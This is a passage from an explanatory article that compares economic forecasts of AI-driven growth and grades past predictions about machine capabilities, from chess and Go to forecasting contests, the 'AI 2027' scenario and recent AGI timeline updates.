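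Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, in a paper they describe as preliminary. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and by 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would otherwise have been. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could have infinite income, so the model stops applying at that point. If 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the paper puts at 0.5% a year.

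For their historical data, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines took over in each period, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in US business since 1950 would have been lost if machines had taken over no new tasks after that year, or at least 57% under a more cautious assumption. They think automation has produced most of the growth so far, and that growth was slow because the tasks still done by people held it back.

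### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly, however capable it becomes. In slides based on their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, a few people start using them, and eventually people and organisations change how they work. Better models speed up the first stage, but the others depend on businesses, customers and regulators. A hospital with a better diagnostic program still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their prediction that the large effects will come "on the timescale of decades".

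Their evidence comes mainly from fields where mistakes are dangerous. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that many systems in use there still rely on decades-old statistical methods. arpitrage's *AI* points out that the obstacles delaying the benefits would also delay the harms.

Measurements of AI at work are mixed. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which AI made people between 14% and 56% faster at particular tasks. But in a 2025 study by the research group METR, experienced programmers who used AI tools on realistic work were slower on average, partly because they had to check what the AI wrote. All of these tools are now old, but the contrast still shows why we can't assume that a whole profession will speed up as much as one task. Brynjolfsson gives the example of radiologists, who have 26 tasks besides reading mammograms,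 such as comforting a worried patient. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task.

According to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, national productivity growth also remains slow despite heavy investment in AI, and some critics conclude that the tools are overhyped. Buteau replies that such a delay is normal, citing the factories Paul David studied. That may be right, but someone could say the same of a technology that was never going to raise productivity, because the figures would look much the same for the first decade or two.

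Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that rules would hold back something so profitable for long. They cite Britain, which tried to keep its industrial machines to itself by banning their export and forbidding skilled workers to leave. People smuggled out machines, plans and workers anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up. But that took about sixty years, so the example is better evidence that valuable technology eventually spreads than that it spreads fast.

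A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that new firms don't have to wait for old ones to reorganise. Amazon could sell books online without the agreement of existing bookshops. A company staffed by AI systems from the start would have no old routines to change, and all its systems could adopt a new method on the same day. It would still need warehouses, customers and permits. How much of the delay would disappear probably depends on how much of it comes from habits inside firms rather than things outside them.

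### Capability or bottlenecks?

The table sets out what each forecast assumes.

| Forecast | What AI can do | What limits the gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Save some of the cost of 4.6% of current tasks | Weak AI and few profitable uses | 0.66% over ten years |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Greatly speed up 19.9% of current tasks | The list of tasks | About 20% over ten years |
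| Jones and Tonetti, cognitive work | Do a third of the economy's work infinitely well | The other two-thirds | About 19% in total |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast automation | Take over tasks as quickly as in the computer industry | Tasks that still need people | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Replace people in most or all tasks | Investment and the cost of computing | Possibly over 30% a year |

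Acemoglu differs from most of the others mainly over capability. He would presumably get a larger estimate if he assumed a system that could do any office job. Jones and Tonetti assume infinite ability at cognitive work and still get a gain of only 19%, so they disagree with people who expect explosive growth about bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also thinks these bottlenecks, or weak links, are the main reason for the divide.

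Both also involve a disagreement about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, largely because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough. Weak links matter less if they keep disappearing, even though each is a serious obstacle while it lasts.

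A superintelligence could, by definition, do the cognitive work that people do. It is less clear how soon it could build robots to rewire a house, or whether patients would accept a robot at their bedside. Jones and Tonetti's results depend on tasks like these.

GDP may also be a poor measure of what such a system could do. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than any effect on growth. Jones adds that the weak links that slow AI's benefits could speed up its harm. An economy needs nearly all its links to work before it grows much faster, but someone using a superhuman programmer to break into the financial system would need to damage only one.

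## Have past predictions understated machines or overstated them?

It is too early to check most economic forecasts for AI, but many predictions made since the 1950s about machines can now be checked. Some badly understated what machines would do, and others overstated it just as badly. Since 2021 researchers have run forecasting contests, which are more informative than famous quotations because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

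### Chess and Go

In 1989, Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, just after his interviewer reminded him that two grandmasters had lost to chess computers. He also thought it absurd that a machine might write a novel or conduct the interview. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* quotes what he wrote in 1996, after losing one game to Deep Blue but winning the match. He had noticed that the computer played without a plan when it had no definite goal, and he thought he had "a few years left". Deep Blue won the rematch fifteen months after the first match.

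Some people expected too much of chess machines. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won.

For Go, the best-known forecasts were too cautious. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave about the same figure that year by extending the programs' recent rate of improvement. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast and two years after the others.

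The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways of being too cautious in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, forecasters have the relevant facts but won't accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, they reason well from what they know but don't allow for a crucial fact that is still undiscovered. For example, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, but within thirty years scientists were working it out from starlight.

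Kasparov's mistake looks like a failure of nerve. The best chess computer of 1989 was about 250 rating points behind him, and at programs' average gain of 43 points a year, it would catch up in about six years. Coulom's mistake was closer to a failure of imagination, because he couldn't have known how well AlphaGo's combination of search and deep neural networks would work. Clarke's distinction doesn't cover people like Simon, who expected too much.

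### Within twenty years

In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 computers still could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. If people always say AI is about 20 years away, whatever the year, their forecasts contain little information about AI. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they would die, and found no support for it.

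Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that comparison. But it may partly reflect who speaks up, since someone who thinks human-level AI is 200 years away has little reason to announce it.

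### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as a miss. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

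Hinton later said he had meant only the reading of scans, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This defence has some merit, but his advice was about careers, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

Forecasts about driving have both understated and overstated what machines could do. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something that would be very hard to program. By 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. Later forecasts were too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years, and in 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to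 the public in October 2020, but only in part of Phoenix, Arizona.

A good demonstration is weak evidence that a self-driving car is reliable. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road, so a self-driving car could make thousands of perfect trips and still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

### What the contests found

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes for predicting how well AI would do on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems that his group had built. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

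The 50.3% result came out on the last possible day, so the forecasts would have looked more accurate with an earlier deadline. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected team, for a separate forecast, and they gave only about a 25% chance of a higher score by 2026. The contest forecasts were also too low for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but slightly too high for a test of recognising pictures altered to fool the system.

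Forecasters can learn from such surprises. A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* reported that Steinhardt's own new predictions were slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, with both results well within the range he expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a larger contest from 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The table shows how likely they considered four results that later happened. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts, and the last row is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

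| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022, so participants had time to learn from the surprise on the MATH benchmark. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky gave AI only a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post about his bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thought it was even less likely.

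The participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. One possible reason for the difference is that companies have to build physical plants for these technologies, while a better AI model can quickly raise a test score.

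More recent forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

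One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2's score came from solving 5 of 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved 3 of the 15, but none had solved more than one. The new model was a real advance, but a percentage based on so few problems makes the advance look bigger than it was.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

Predictions about mathematics have been even further off, if OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations holds up. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. In 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd, who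 expected faster progress than most, had given AI a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

At least one person overestimated machines. Aidan McLau estimated that an OpenAI model would probably solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. If the proof is correct, his estimate was nine months too early and the median researcher's was 28 years too late. But mathematicians may take several years to confirm the proof, so nobody can score these forecasts yet.

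### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which AI systems take over the coding at a leading company, then its research, and become superintelligent within the year. The story includes figures for particular months, so the group could check its predictions for 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that actual progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

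Among the benchmarks, progress fell furthest short of the scenario's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than predicted, but its annual revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion.

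The overall grade depends on how the group combines the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged the results within each subject first. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%. The group also found an error in its published graph of how quickly AI would handle longer coding tasks. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind it.

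A low grade doesn't necessarily mean the authors overestimated AI. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, their own forecasts were later than 2027. Anyone who treats the scenario as their best guess is therefore judging them by an earlier opinion.

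The comparison has also since changed. Todd notes that the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

### Are scores too low and social effects too high?

These cases suggest that people may underestimate benchmark scores but predict dates that are too early and social effects that are too large. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a good test of this, because the same 421 people predicted both scores and social effects for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group as a whole was not sceptical about AI.

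| Question | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | right |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
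| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | too high |

Forecasts of benchmark scores tend to be too low, partly because researchers usually pick benchmarks on which AI still does badly, and a record score can only go up. When the record on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had less room to rise, since the best was already about 72% when many people answered, and those forecasts were too high.

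People guessed far too low on the companies' revenue, the most important social effect in the table, which weakens the claim about social effects. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because tripling the correct figure still gives only $19.2 billion. Todd reports that most forecasters also underestimated how much office and other work people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025, expecting 4% of tasks when the figure was 5.7%. He adds that forecasters mostly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now, and were right.

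Public opinion and propaganda fit the pattern better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* looks back at Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for the following five years, which got a great deal right. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. It did so three years earlier, but the wave of AI-generated propaganda he expected never came. The difference might arise because customers can start paying for a useful product at once, while voters may take much longer to change their minds, but there are too few cases to be sure.

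Predicted dates have been both too early and too late, seemingly depending on who made the prediction. Company leaders and enthusiasts tend to expect advances too soon, while researchers in surveys have tended to expect them too late. Musk, for example, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Todd finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic overall, since what they promised in six months usually arrived in six to eighteen months.

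Famous examples are misleading, because people mostly repeat the predictions that look silly afterwards. A writer who thinks people underrate machines will quote Kasparov, and one who thinks AI is all hype will quote Simon. Hardly anyone quotes Levy, who was right. The AI Forecast Ledger chooses the "loudest public predictions" and finds that only one of the five it has settled came true. Someone who read only that list would conclude that people overestimate AI, but would conclude the opposite from the olympiad forecasts alone.

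Forecasters who know about their past mistakes can still repeat them. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the survey, made new predictions in January 2026. By early March, her prediction for the length of software task that AI can handle already looked too low, she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

### How the dates have moved

Most forecasts of general AI have moved much closer, though they use different definitions.

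| Who | What they are predicting | Earlier median | Newest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who publish at leading AI venues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (asked in 2016) | 2042 (asked in December 2024) |
| Users of Metaculus | AGI | about 2070 (in 2020) | 2033 (early 2026) |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work | not available | 2050 (spring 2026) |
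| Kokotajlo | AI makes a company's human AI researchers unnecessary | end of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

The researchers' figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about AI Impacts' surveys, and the Metaculus figures from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The researchers' date moved earlier with each new survey, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. If they had fully used the evidence, each new survey should have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier. Three moves are too few to prove a bias, but they suggest that the earlier surveys put the date too late.

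Those answers also depend heavily on the wording. Respondents gave a median date of 2098 when asked when machines could take over every occupation, rather than every task, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

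Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a wide range for the arrival of AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The experts gave their date on the condition that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Superforecasters said 2047. The panel also predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

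The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the project, using a new model, forecast superintelligence in 2034. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo now expected AI to replace a company's programmers in mid-2028 instead of late 2029, partly because he thought the length of tasks AI can handle was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5.

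A small change in the doubling time can shift a forecast by more than a year. Going from three-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, requires a little over nine doublings. That takes about three years if each doubling takes 4 months, and more than four years if each takes 5.5. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length of task would be enough to replace programmers, or how much the doubling will speed up.

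On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their predicted dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. They all now expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down.

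Others have reacted similarly. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports experts saying that superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

### Past the human level

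Nearly all of these predictions were about when machines would do something people could already do. We can learn little from an error in the date about how capable machines will become afterwards. For example, Hut was wrong about when a computer would beat the best Go players, but we can't infer from his mistake how much better than them it is possible to play.

Forecasts of benchmark scores don't help either, because the scores stop at 100%. AI systems have also had human writing to learn from and people to mark their work, and they may improve more slowly without these. The Navier–Stokes proof is more relevant, because no person had solved the problem, but few other fields have such a quick way to check an answer.

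The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between participants' accuracy on its short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI. Short-term accuracy is therefore little help in deciding which forecasters to trust about superintelligence.

More of the contest's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does say so, the surprise would again be about machines reaching the human level.
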